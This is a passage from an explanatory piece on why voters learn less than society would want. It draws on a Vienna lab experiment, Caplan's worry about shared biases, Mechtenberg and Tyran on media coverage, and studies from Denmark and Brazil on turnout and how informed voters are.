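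In the even race from the earlier section on becoming informed, with its original cost curve, a person who gave everyone in a large electorate the same weight would study for about 40 minutes. The best amount for society was 11 hours. So voters would still learn far too little even if the generosity seen in Vienna extended fully to a million strangers. It probably doesn't extend that far, because the students could see from each round's results how many of the others had bought a signal, while a voter never finds out who else studied.

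The students also had an easier task than voters do. They knew that one company was right for everyone, how accurate their signal was, and how much each extra signal would help. They had no party loyalties to protect, and their mistakes were independent of one another. So the experiments can't show whether voters who study more would overcome the shared biases that worry Caplan.

Real elections also encourage learning in some ways. Mechtenberg and Tyran point out that the media report more on an issue when citizens are about to vote on it, which makes learning easier, and that people may study to avoid looking foolish in front of others. They also cite a natural experiment in Denmark in which better-informed people were more likely to vote. Another study, in Brazil, found that forcing people to vote didn't make them better informed. If that holds elsewhere, policies that raise turnout won't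 lead people to learn more unless they also make learning easier or more rewarding.
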